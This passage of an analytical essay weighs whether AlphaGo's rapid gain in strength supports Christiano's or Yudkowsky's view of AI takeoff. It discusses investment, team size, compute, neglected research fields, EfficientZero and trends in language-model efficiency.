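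Christiano accepted that Go is relevant but attributed the jump to investment. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, and then a large laboratory entered. Because so little money and effort had gone into Go, many improvements were still easy to find. He expected progress to look fairly ordinary if Elo ratings were plotted against research spending as well as time. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail, so this was mostly a prediction.

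Christiano also tried to measure the jump. He estimated that AlphaGo Fan was four to five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, about what four years of progress at one stone a year would have produced. AlphaGo Zero's further gain of about eight stones impressed him more. He first put that program around six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs, a gain that would have taken 16 years at 200 points a year but took about five, which put it 11 years ahead. After considering hardware and inflated self-play ratings, he gave about ten years as his best guess.

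This is close to the 9.4 years in the table. Christiano's explanation therefore has to account for a jump of roughly ten years by the end of 2017, although programs beat the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule.

Brundage had made a similar argument about effort before the Lee match. He thought AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people, which included computer Go experts such as Silver and Huang, was more comparable to the teams behind Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson than to anything earlier in computer Go. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program, DQN, to Go and got the same result.

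Brundage also wrote that if self-play alone proved sufficient, people should consider these methods more general and scalable. AlphaGo Zero met that condition 19 months later. By his standard, reliance on expert knowledge is less of a reason to discount DeepMind's later programs than AlphaGo Fan.

A lack of investment can also make the eventual jump larger. Brundage imagined a project like AlphaGo starting 10 or 20 years later, on much faster computers. The same method might then have taken programs from amateur to superhuman in one jump, because hardware would have kept improving while nobody was using it for Go.

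### How much the larger team explains

Adjusting for effort requires knowing how much strength a larger team adds, and nobody has measured this for Go. Growing a team from two people to sixteen doubles it three times. If each doubling added half a stone, the larger team would account for a stone and a half of AlphaGo Fan's lead of four to five stones, leaving much of the lead to DeepMind's ideas and hardware. If each doubling added a stone and a half, the larger team would account for the whole lead.

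The later programs are harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run used about a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo Fan's training, so computation rose steeply along with strength, which fits Christiano's account. But KataGo succeeded with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's training computation, which shows that much of this computation was unnecessary once people knew what worked.

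Adjusting for spending is necessary for judging whether DeepMind's ideas were unusually productive. It can mislead when judging whether AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, because a burst of spending can surprise people as much as a new idea can. The spending can also be part of the jump, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a promising result may persuade a company to invest a hundred million dollars in scaling up one system.

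### What happened inside DeepMind

A jump in the public record may have been a series of smaller steps inside DeepMind. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded many designs of increasing strength, its researchers would have seen gradual progress.

DeepMind's tests of incomplete versions of AlphaGo show that the advance could have come in smaller steps. If three teams had introduced the policy network, the value network and the cluster a year apart, the record would have risen by about two ranks, then two more, then one. That would still have been faster than the old trend, but much less startling than a rise of five ranks at once.

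However, DeepMind ran these tests on parts of a finished program, so they don't show the order in which it developed the parts or how long each took. The public record has only two early data points, the move-prediction network of December 2014 and the Fan Hui match ten months later. Strength could have risen steadily between those dates or mostly in one month.

Smooth progress inside the company would support Christiano's argument that people close to a technology can anticipate it. It would be less useful to outsiders, who have to forecast from what companies publish.

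### Neglected fields and crowded ones

Christiano expects smooth progress because he thinks that once AI is close to transforming the economy, investors will be spending so much on it that no team can leap ahead by trying something obvious that others have neglected. He granted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

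Chess had attracted more sustained work than Go, and chess programs took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating the world champion. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. This fits the idea that progress is less smooth in neglected fields, though the two games differ in many other ways.

The 2021 discussions also covered a newer case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. It seemed to need only about a quarter as much experience as the best comparable version of MuZero, a DeepMind program. Yudkowsky considered this a large leap on an important research problem. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning from so little play, and that a fourfold gain in a year was not very surprising in such an area.

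Yudkowsky then asked why the AI that transforms the world could not come from a similarly neglected area of research. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected that any AI close to transforming the world would already have attracted far more work than language models had in 2021. He also agreed that progress would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI rose as AlphaZero's strength had. They therefore disagree much less about Go itself than about whether transformative AI will come from a field like it.

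Deciding what counts as a field is also difficult. Before 2014, few people were using deep networks to play Go, but many were working on deep networks in general. Someone who sees a jump can usually define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. Christiano's claim is therefore easier to test if he specifies in advance how much investment should rule out a jump of a given size.

Progress in language models, a far more crowded field, may look smoother for another reason. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 to just two changes, which implies very uneven progress in methods. But both changes help more at larger scales, and developers scaled up their models over several years, so much of the benefit would have arrived gradually. In Go, DeepMind introduced a new method and a cluster large enough to exploit it at the same time.
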